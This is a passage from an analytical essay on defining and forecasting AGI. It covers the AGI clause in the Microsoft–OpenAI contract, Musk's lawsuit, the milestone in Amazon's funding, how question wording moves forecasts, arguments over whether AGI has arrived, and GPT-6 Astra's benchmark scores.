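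His caution is reasonable. The April summary doesn't mention AGI or the panel, and its phrase about technology progress applies only to the revenue share. The exclusive rights have ended, so they no longer depend on AGI. The companies may have dropped the AGI condition from the research licence and the computing limits too, or may have left them out of a short announcement. The best evidence that no AGI condition remained is Brockman's remark in September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, since he didn't make an exception for research.

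The clause had already lost much of its force in October 2025, when Microsoft secured access to models built after AGI. AGI could still have affected money, methods and exclusivity, but the April amendment removed most of those effects.

### What each side gained from fixed dates

The fixed end date for the revenue share protects Microsoft if the panel verifies AGI early, and OpenAI if the panel verifies it late or never. If the panel had verified AGI at the start of 2028, Microsoft's share would have ended then under the October terms, and the new terms give it three more years. If verification had come only in 2035, or never, the October summary included no other end date, but OpenAI can now stop paying after 2030. The cap also protects OpenAI if its revenue grows faster than expected.

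If OpenAI expected AGI sooner than Microsoft did, both companies had a reason to keep the clause that could end OpenAI's payments early. Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion for each year from 2027 to 2030, until the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI saw a 20% chance of that at the start of each year, it would expect to pay $23.6 billion in total. If Microsoft put the yearly chance at only 5%, it would expect to receive $35.2 billion. Both would then prefer the old clause to a fixed payment of $30 billion, so they must have had other reasons to drop it.

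OpenAI had at least two reasons to end the clause. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that it took the first formal step a few weeks later. Investors can estimate the cost of payments that end in 2030 much more easily than the cost of payments that end when an unnamed panel recognises AGI. OpenAI also gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider.

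Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue or worry about an AGI declaration. It gave up exclusivity, but Foley's colleague Wes Miller thought that doing so should help with regulators concerned about customers locked in to Microsoft. Another colleague, David Berry, noted that Microsoft could now pick the best models from several companies, while OpenAI's models would have to be among the best to attract cloud providers.

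After the change, OpenAI can no longer withhold AGI from Microsoft before the end of 2032, a drawback that neither company mentioned in its announcement. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2027, Microsoft will have a licence to it for about five years, which the 2019 exclusion was meant to prevent. However, OpenAI can now license the same technology to others, which reduces the concentration of power.

### Triggers that one party controls or a court can't measure

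Contract lawyers have good reason to avoid a clause like the original one, because under American contract law a promise is illusory if the person who makes it remains completely free not to keep it. A landlord who lets a flat "until I decide that it has become luxurious" has promised the tenant very little, particularly if luxurious flats bring higher rents. Microsoft was in a similar position, because its access to new models lasted until OpenAI's board decided that the company had built AGI.

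Courts often uphold such agreements by requiring a party to use its discretion in good faith. If OpenAI had declared AGI and Microsoft had sued, a judge might have asked whether the board honestly believed its declaration, instead of whether the model was AGI. That question would have been easier to answer, because directors' emails and internal papers are direct evidence of what the board believed. But the case could have taken years, and meanwhile neither company would have known whether Microsoft could sell OpenAI's newest model.

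Judges regularly apply vague contract terms, such as "reasonable" delay and "material" breach, but they can draw on earlier cases and on what is normal in a trade. There was no precedent or customary practice for recognising AGI, so a judge would have had to hear each side's experts interpret "most economically valuable work" and choose between them.

### Musk asks a court to find that GPT-4 is AGI

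Elon Musk asked a court to do much the same thing. He helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued in March 2024 and refiled the case in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026).

HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* reproduces the relevant part of the later complaint. Musk first asked the court to declare Microsoft's licence void because it violated OpenAI's nonprofit mission. If the court found the licence valid, he asked it to rule that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and OpenAI's other "next generation" language models were AGI, and so fell outside the licence under the exclusion OpenAI had written. If Musk had won, Microsoft would have lost its rights to the models it was building its products on, without any decision by OpenAI's board.

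The defendants denied that these models were AGI. On the Charter's wording, they were surely right about GPT-4, which could pass many exams but couldn't do most jobs without a person directing it. But the denial was slightly awkward for OpenAI, because its leverage over Microsoft depended on being able to declare that some later model was AGI.

Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* reports that the securities lawyer Andrew Stoltmann expected Musk to have great difficulty with his wider case, which argued that the Microsoft partnership broke OpenAI's original commitments. Stoltmann considered those commitments illusory promises, which courts generally don't enforce.

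The question about GPT-4 did not go to the jury in 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* describes two claims against OpenAI and two of its co-founders, that they had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late on both claims, so they didn't need to consider whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury's role was advisory and that the judge accepted its verdict the same day. Fortune (2026) notes that the jury made no finding on the merits. Musk's request thus ended without a ruling on whether any model was AGI.

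### Amazon's $35 billion and a blacked-out milestone

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may also have depended partly on AGI. In February 2026 The Information reported that the two companies were still negotiating terms under which Amazon would invest $15 billion immediately, and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a public listing. Reuters couldn't verify the report at the time, according to The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*.

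The companies signed on 27 February. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), its official notice to investors, confirms the $35 billion and the listing condition, but refers to the other condition only as "specified milestones". The agreement, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), calls it a "Mandatory Funding Event", but the definition is blacked out in the published copy. The visible text doesn't mention AGI.

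Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the hidden milestone wasn't AGI. But Altman's statement could be true even if the milestone was AGI, because the reported condition would have triggered a $35 billion payment from Amazon, not ended the deal.

The deadlines are a better clue to what the funding event was. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the event, and Amazon then had five business days to pay, so the event had to be something people could date almost to the day. A revenue figure, a benchmark score or a formal declaration would fit that requirement much better than a general sense that AGI had arrived. If the milestone was called AGI, the parties must have defined it much more precisely than the Charter does.

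The listing condition is public and illustrates what drafters prefer. OpenAI controls whether it goes public, just as it once controlled whether to declare AGI, so control by one party isn't always a problem. But to get the money, OpenAI has to notify Amazon and file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, rather than just describe itself as a listed company, and anyone can check the date of the public filing. The agreement also names the courts that would hear a dispute, expires at the end of 2028 if Amazon hasn't paid by then, and states that only the parties can enforce it. Musk asked a judge whether OpenAI had met the milestone in Microsoft's licence, but an outsider would find it hard to do the same under this agreement.

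PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon invested $13.7 billion of the $35 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion by 31 July. OpenAI still hadn't gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for paying early. According to Zhang Yaqi's Chinese summary for Wallstreetcn, the Financial Times described the milestone as a major AI breakthrough and reported that OpenAI had met neither condition. Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI had renegotiated its contract with Microsoft, which had considered legal action over the Amazon partnership. The agreement allowed Amazon to buy the remaining shares at any time, so its payment is no evidence that OpenAI had reached AGI, even by the undisclosed definition.

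## How much the wording of the question moves the forecast

Amazon and OpenAI could agree on a milestone in private and redact its definition, but forecasters work from published questions. Different groups have answered differently worded questions about AGI at about the same time, and their forecasts are years or sometimes decades apart, although part of the difference comes from who answered.

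Metaculus offers the closest comparison because it asks the same pool of users both of its main questions. The table shows the community median, which is the date by which forecasters' combined distribution gives a 50% chance that the question's criteria will be met.

| When | Weak AGI question | General AI question |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 11 December 2026 | January 2032 |
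| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | – | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | Spring 2028 | August 2032 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

According to figures Hadshar collected, the general question's stricter conditions added 12 years to the forecast in October 2022. By October 2026, they added only a little over three years. The forecasts for both questions had once been much later. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the weak question's median had reached January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020. January 2026 has since passed without the question resolving.

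A third Metaculus question asks how many months will separate "(weak) AGI" from the first superintelligent AI. In October 2025 the median answer was 32.8 months. Adding that to the weak question's median gives July 2030, almost three years before the median for the general question. Taken literally, the site's users expected superintelligence well before a system that could pass the general question's tests, which include exams and building a model car. Adding medians is crude, and only 332 people had answered the question about months. But the wording probably contributed too, since "superintelligence" suggests runaway progress and the general question makes people think about the robotics needed to assemble small parts.

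### Why the dates moved later while models improved

From the end of 2024 to June 2026, the median date on Anthony Aguirre's weak question moved later almost as fast as time passed, staying about two years away. Much of this shift would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. At the end of 2024, forecasters had put a quarter of their probability on dates before 10 September 2025. When that day passed, they had to move that quarter to later dates. If they kept the rest of the forecast in proportion, the new median would be the date by which the old forecast had reached 62.5%, probably around early 2028. The actual median in October 2025 was a few months earlier, so the forecasters had, if anything, become slightly more optimistic.

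The same calculation explains less of the 38-month delay in the general question's median between February and October 2025. In February, Metaculus forecasters had put a quarter of their probability on dates before October 2026, so perhaps a tenth had expired by October 2025. That would delay the median by roughly a year and a half. Forecasters also seem to have been unusually optimistic in February. A copy of the Metaculus page from around December 2024 shows a median of January 2032, only 17 months earlier than the October 2025 median. OpenAI announced its o3 model between that copy and February, and the announcement may have caused a temporary burst of optimism.

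Forecasters might also have been disappointed by the technology, since models can improve and still fall short of expectations. The evidence is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the scenario's measurable predictions and found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most other forecasters had expected much less progress than AI 2027 did, and AI beat their expectations on several benchmarks. Disappointment therefore probably explains little of the delay.

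The conditions themselves explain the rest better. In February 2025 Ånestrand judged that AI was furthest from meeting the robotics and APPS conditions, and that coding was improving quickly while robotics lagged behind. If the robotics condition determines the date, progress in chatbots barely changes the forecast. Forecasts without a robotics condition behaved differently. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in early 2026. The median for the general question on Metaculus moved only two months, from April 2033 in February to February 2033 in June. One person's forecast isn't directly comparable to a crowd's, but the contrast is consistent with this explanation.

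Metaculus could have separated these causes by also collecting a date for each condition. Without those dates, it's hard to tell why the general median moved 27 months earlier between June and October 2026. No robot is known to have built the car in those months. Forecasters may have started to expect that AI would soon speed up robotics research, or they may have become more optimistic overall.

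### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known effect of wording. It describes an AI Impacts survey, conducted in autumn 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Random groups received different versions of the questions. In one group, 1,714 people estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, 774 people estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both versions told respondents to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

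| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The researchers' answers put 69 years between machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people and machines being able to do the same for every occupation. Yet an occupation seems to be a collection of tasks. If a machine can find the leak, cut the pipe, solder the joint and calm the customer, all better and more cheaply than a plumber, it's hard to see what part of plumbing is left. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether the researchers really expected AI to surpass people at everything, including AI research, and then leave most of the world unchanged for generations.

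Grace and colleagues said they didn't know what caused the gap, but they suggested several possibilities. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For this to explain the gap, the others would have had to think a lasting disruption very likely. Respondents might also have thought of occupations as more physical than tasks. But when asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77), so most don't seem to have seen robotics as an obstacle. Some may have ignored the instruction to predict when machines could do the work, and instead predicted when employers would replace people.

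The order of the questions is perhaps the most plausible cause. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, and then think of a job that would be automated even later. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may find it harder to believe that machines will soon do every job. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents about all occupations first.

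Even the format of the answer changed the forecast. Half of the respondents named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the other half estimated its chance of happening by given years. For machines that can do every task, people who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who estimated probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so their 2047 date gives the two equal weight.

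A later analysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combines the answers about tasks and occupations, and recommends reporting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is harder to remember than a single year but reflects the disagreement more accurately. People who want to make a point tend to cite only the 2047 date for tasks or the 2116 date for occupations. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, for example, cited 2116 as evidence that experts expect AGI much later than AI companies do, and left out 2047.

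### Asking what a philosopher will say

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people spent four months forecasting and trying to change each other's minds. Besides the question on "advanced AI", the organisers asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI existed. A survey after the tournament added two more definitions. Hadshar gives the median answers.

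| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| AGI by 2070: cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or changes the world as profoundly | 13% | 25% |
| Transformative AI by 2070: world output exceeds its previous peak by over 15% in a year | 3.8% | 16% |
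| The same growth by 2100, from any cause | 3% | 10% |

Asking about Bostrom has some of the advantages of an announcement market, and he has no product to sell, but forecasters must guess his standard for AGI. They also seem to have stopped thinking about him personally when forecasting distant dates. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so an 85% chance makes sense only if the rules allowed a substitute or people were forecasting AGI itself.

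The experts put the chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists at 45.5%. In a later survey, they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 25% when the definition required AI to replace human labour or have a comparable effect. The definition probably explains much, but not all, of that difference. At most 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, compared with 59 in the later survey, which offered no reward for accuracy.

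The answers about economic growth are more revealing because the same numbers of people answered both questions in the same survey. The survey defined "transformative AI" purely by growth, so any year of growth that counted by 2070 would also count by 2100. A consistent person would therefore give the 2100 question at least as high a probability. Yet both groups' medians were lower for 2100, with the experts' falling from 16% to 10%. Mentioning AI probably reminded people why the economy might grow so fast, while the question that didn't mention it made them think of ordinary growth of a few percent a year.

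Wording doesn't explain every difference between forecasts. Under nearly the same conditions, the choice of forecasters moved the date by up to 20 years. The tournament's question on advanced AI should have been easier to satisfy than Metaculus' general AI question, since it required the Atari game instead of the robot. Yet in October 2022 Metaculus users gave an earlier date, 2040, than the tournament's experts (2046) or superforecasters (2060).

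### Asking what a panel will agree on

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 that asked whether over half of the panel would *agree* before 2100 that AGI existed. The survey defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

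The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that the panel would eventually agree that AGI exists. Assuming it does, their median dates were 2050 and 2047 respectively. The experts' 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Including that chance moves the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not to roughly 2057, because the probability assuming eventual agreement has to reach 62.5% before the overall probability reaches 50%.

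Predicting the panel's opinion is also different from predicting AI progress. An earlier survey asked what share of panellists would choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the best description of 2030, and the average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist who was sure that progress would be moderate, and expected a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would have answered 25% while giving rapid progress no chance. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected its report after critics pointed out the mistake.

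### Forecasts that leave out the word AGI

Some forecasters avoid the term "AGI". The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, predicts milestones defined by what AI could replace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use two of them in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought the first would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

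Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. Extrapolating straight-line growth in the quality of AI's research judgement put the superhuman researcher at around the third quarter of 2027, and extrapolating from reported gains in researchers' productivity put it in mid-2028. A fuller model, in which AI speeds up its own development, gave February 2027. With the milestone fixed, the methods differed by less than a year and a half, although they came from one team and relied on overlapping data.

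The top-expert milestone is in most respects harder to reach than the panel's definition of AGI, which requires beating only the 90th percentile on 90% of tasks. Yet the AI Futures Project's forecast is more than 20 years earlier than the panel's. The extra conditions on cost and agreement can't plausibly explain that gap, so most of it must come from different beliefs about AI and from the six months between the forecasts.

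These milestones are easier to discuss than AGI but not much easier to resolve, since no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers to prove that it values the AI more. The group also has to connect each milestone to something measurable. It first used METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in skilled-human time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite one does. Kokotajlo's forecast for automated coding had moved earlier partly because he lowered the time horizon he required from three years to one after a new Claude model impressed him.

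Questions about a named benchmark or revenue figure avoid this step, and people can check the answers soon afterwards. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of such forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
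| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a long-unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI published its AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

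Todd had expected faster progress on both benchmarks than most forecasters did, but his forecasts were still much too slow. He could learn this within two years because nobody disputes what counts as a score of 94%. He had also argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but no outcome so far can show whether he was right.

*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) says that the *State of AI Report*, an annual industry review, graded its ten predictions from the previous year as two right, five partly right and three wrong. The report counted a prediction with several conditions as right only if all of them had come true. The last prediction on its new list is "AGI 2027", with no definition, so its writers will have to choose a standard in a year's time, after seeing the result.

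Clear questions still leave some choices to the scorer. Lifland and Kokotajlo got about 65% by averaging categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%.

### Do narrow questions miss what people care about?

A forecaster could be right about every benchmark and still not know whether AI will take people's jobs, one of the main reasons people ask about AGI. Todd's own results support this objection. AI reached his 2026 forecast for FrontierMath a year early, but he and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

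One reply is to ask directly about jobs and output. Government statistics can settle a question about the employment rate, and a change in that rate matters to people whether or not they would call its cause AGI. Broad definitions don't guarantee relevance either. A reader of AI Impacts' survey results objected that AI could kill everyone before machines could do every task or every occupation, so even those milestones might be little help in judging the danger.

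Narrow questions can also be more informative than they look. Todd had expected a wide gap between FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers, and original mathematics. AI had nearly saturated FrontierMath by the month OpenAI published the Millennium Prize solution, so the benchmark was a better guide to mathematical discovery than he had thought, but a poor guide to employment. He could learn this only because he had forecast each separately.

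## Claims that AGI has arrived, and the standards they are judged by

A claim that AGI has arrived covers many abilities at once, whereas a forecast about a single benchmark depends only on that benchmark. People who have read the same test results can therefore still reach opposite conclusions about AGI. Some say it is here, others say it isn't, and others think the question is a poor one.

### The argument that AGI is already here

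Four academics argued in Nature that existing language models were AGI, seven months before Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests) and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. According to Johnson, who described their argument for the University of California, they define general intelligence by both breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance in each).

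They argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. Nor does a system have to work like a human brain or exceed human ability. They then look for evidence at three levels: adequate conversation, expert performance (such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields), and revolutionary discovery. They think leading models have reached the first two, and they don't require the third because so few people achieve it.

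Chen and colleagues mainly argue that we should judge machines by the rule we use for other people, whom we credit with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without inspecting their brains. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of their replies to objections, most of which apply this rule. They argue that hallucinations don't disqualify a model, because people also misremember things and assert them confidently, and that a model that acts only when asked could still be intelligent, just as an oracle could.

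The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments that behaviour can't settle the matter, because an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible message would converse perfectly without being intelligent. Nobody could build such a table, since there are about 10⁴²⁹ possible messages of 300 letters and spaces and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin thinks this is irrelevant, because the example still shows that good output doesn't guarantee intelligence. He is right, but Chen and colleagues treat behaviour only as evidence. Because the table is impossible to build, a system that answers new questions well must be doing more than looking up replies.

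Maudlin's other argument is harder to answer. A shopper recognises fruit at a glance, but would look more closely after learning that many people were making imitation fruit. Developers train language models on human writing, so a humanlike answer is weaker evidence of intelligence from a model than from a person. That justifies testing machines harder than we test each other, but not ignoring the results.

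### The argument that it isn't

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues have lowered the standard. Researchers originally used "AGI" for systems that adapt to new environments and tasks. Benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers increasingly train models to do well on them.

They add that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even ones they hadn't seen before, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason abstractly. In a more recent study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models' ratings often matched the people's, but when the evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models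 gave confident verdicts.

Their best evidence, the news study, concerns behaviour. The researchers found the difference by choosing cases in which a careful judge and a fluent guesser would act differently. So the two camps disagree more about which behaviour to test than about whether to judge by behaviour.

Some of the limits they list have already weakened. They wrote that models struggle with long tasks and that AI's successes in mathematics mostly recombine existing techniques, but a general-purpose model has since finished a 50-hour Pokémon game, and OpenAI's AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem. Their doubts about reliability in unfamiliar, real-world conditions have held up better.

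### The argument that it's a poor question

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject the question of whether AGI has arrived in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that the atomic bomb was a milestone for the Manhattan Project because everyone could see whether it had exploded and it affected the war immediately. They argue that no particular level of AI capability stands out in that way, and that the economic effects will depend on decades of adoption.

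They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each. Definitions based on economic effects, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, describe the world as much as the system, so nobody can apply them to a new model in a laboratory. Definitions based on inner workings are hard to check because researchers can't easily observe whether a model understands or plans as people do. Definitions based on behaviour usually rely on benchmarks that a developer can beat without making anything useful.

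Kapoor and Narayanan were responding to claims that OpenAI's o3 model was AGI. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was, and Ethan Mollick called it a "jagged AGI". Since then people have made the same claim about language models in general and about GPT-6 Astra. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) settled on "proto-AGI" for Astra. People keep announcing AGI and disagreeing about whether it has arrived, so it isn't as easy to recognise as an explosion.

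However, they go too far in saying that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. In early 2025 a declaration by OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from new technology. They could answer that the two companies created this effect by contract and later removed it the same way.

They also concede they could be wrong about self-improving AI, which might have abrupt effects, and they want early warning of it. Definitions of AGI don't provide that warning, because a system could meet one without being able to speed up AI research, or the reverse. This exception matters more now than when they wrote, given METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress.

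Hanna and Bender (2025) are more hostile to the term, arguing in *The Myth of AGI* that its definitions mainly suit the economic interests of the people trying to build it, or a set of fringe ideologies. Their argument fits the $100 billion profit threshold well, but it doesn't explain why academics with no stake in OpenAI disagree just as much about how to define AGI.

### Astra and the tests researchers have proposed

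A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared the model with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. For some abilities, it used Astra's own results, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It treated these results as evidence about components of general intelligence and didn't conclude from them that Astra was AGI.

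The society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. That inference is risky for the imitation game, because GPT-4.5's result depended heavily on its prompt, and Astra's presumably would too.

The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something that its designers can't explain from its design. It dates from a time when programmers wrote a system's rules themselves. Developers of language models can seldom explain why a model wrote one sentence rather than another, so almost any chatbot passes on a literal reading, though perhaps none does if "it learned this from its training data" counts as an explanation.

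Astra has not been directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Some of the older proposals would take considerable effort to run, such as the employment test, which measures whether a machine can do ordinary paid jobs.

The society also declined to credit Astra with the Millennium Prize result, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, because a stronger internal model had found the proof. OpenAI used Astra to convert that proof into a form a computer could check. Metaculus' unified-system rule applies the same principle.

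### Two scores on the same games

Astra's most discussed result is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan how to win. People can solve every game. Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

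Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The model is then like a chess player who forgets everything between moves and has to reconstruct her plan from her notes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

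| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning preserved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 60 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 36 |

The two headline scores also came from different reasoning settings, maximum effort for the 62.7% and high effort for the 99.9%. With both at high effort, the gap is 45 points instead of 37. When Astra had only its notes, more effort raised its score substantially. It also lowered the cost, from about $48,000 at medium effort to about $26,000 at maximum, because Astra solved the games in fewer moves. When Astra kept its earlier reasoning, the extra effort made almost no difference. The standard harness therefore seems to measure partly how well Astra writes notes to itself.

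The right score depends on the purpose. Pickr's *ChatGPT moves to Astra in 6, but is it any smarter?* compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. If those models had only their notes, they should be compared with Astra's 62.7% instead. The 99.9% score is more informative for judging whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because people also keep their train of thought while playing and the adapter adds no knowledge of the game.

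ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Even a perfect score on its benchmark shows this ability for only one kind of puzzle, and the foundation cautioned that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove AGI. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes the foundation's statement about Astra: "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

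Live Science reported in October that independent researchers and benchmark makers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That worry seems less serious for ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize ran the tests itself on games it doesn't fully publish.

### Ten abilities, scored separately

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Rather than rely on any one benchmark, it divides cognition into ten abilities worth 10 points each, and an AI needs all 100 points to count as AGI. This scheme draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on human ability tests.

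| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total hides large differences between the separate scores. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, so it could solve a hard equation but couldn't remember a week later what a user had taught it. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. Astra would probably gain points for reasoning, given its results on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Those results don't show that it would gain any for long-term memory, because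 the benchmark doesn't test whether it remembers a game afterwards.

A pass mark of 100 makes the definition very strict. A system with full marks for everything except long-term memory would score 90 and fail. So would a person with severe amnesia who could still reason, talk and calculate, though few people would deny that such a person has general intelligence. Many healthy adults would also lose points, for example on calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they set out to describe a well-educated adult's whole range of abilities, and that a permanent inability to learn is a large gap in it. Still, people could easily disagree about whether the points missing from a score of 95 mattered.

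The scheme specifies tasks instead of providing a fixed dataset, so people assess an AI by hand and may choose different questions. That makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two assessors might reach different totals for the same AI.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the 33 people who signed that definition, had already committed himself to another standard. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

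| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and summarise it without spoilers; understand a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

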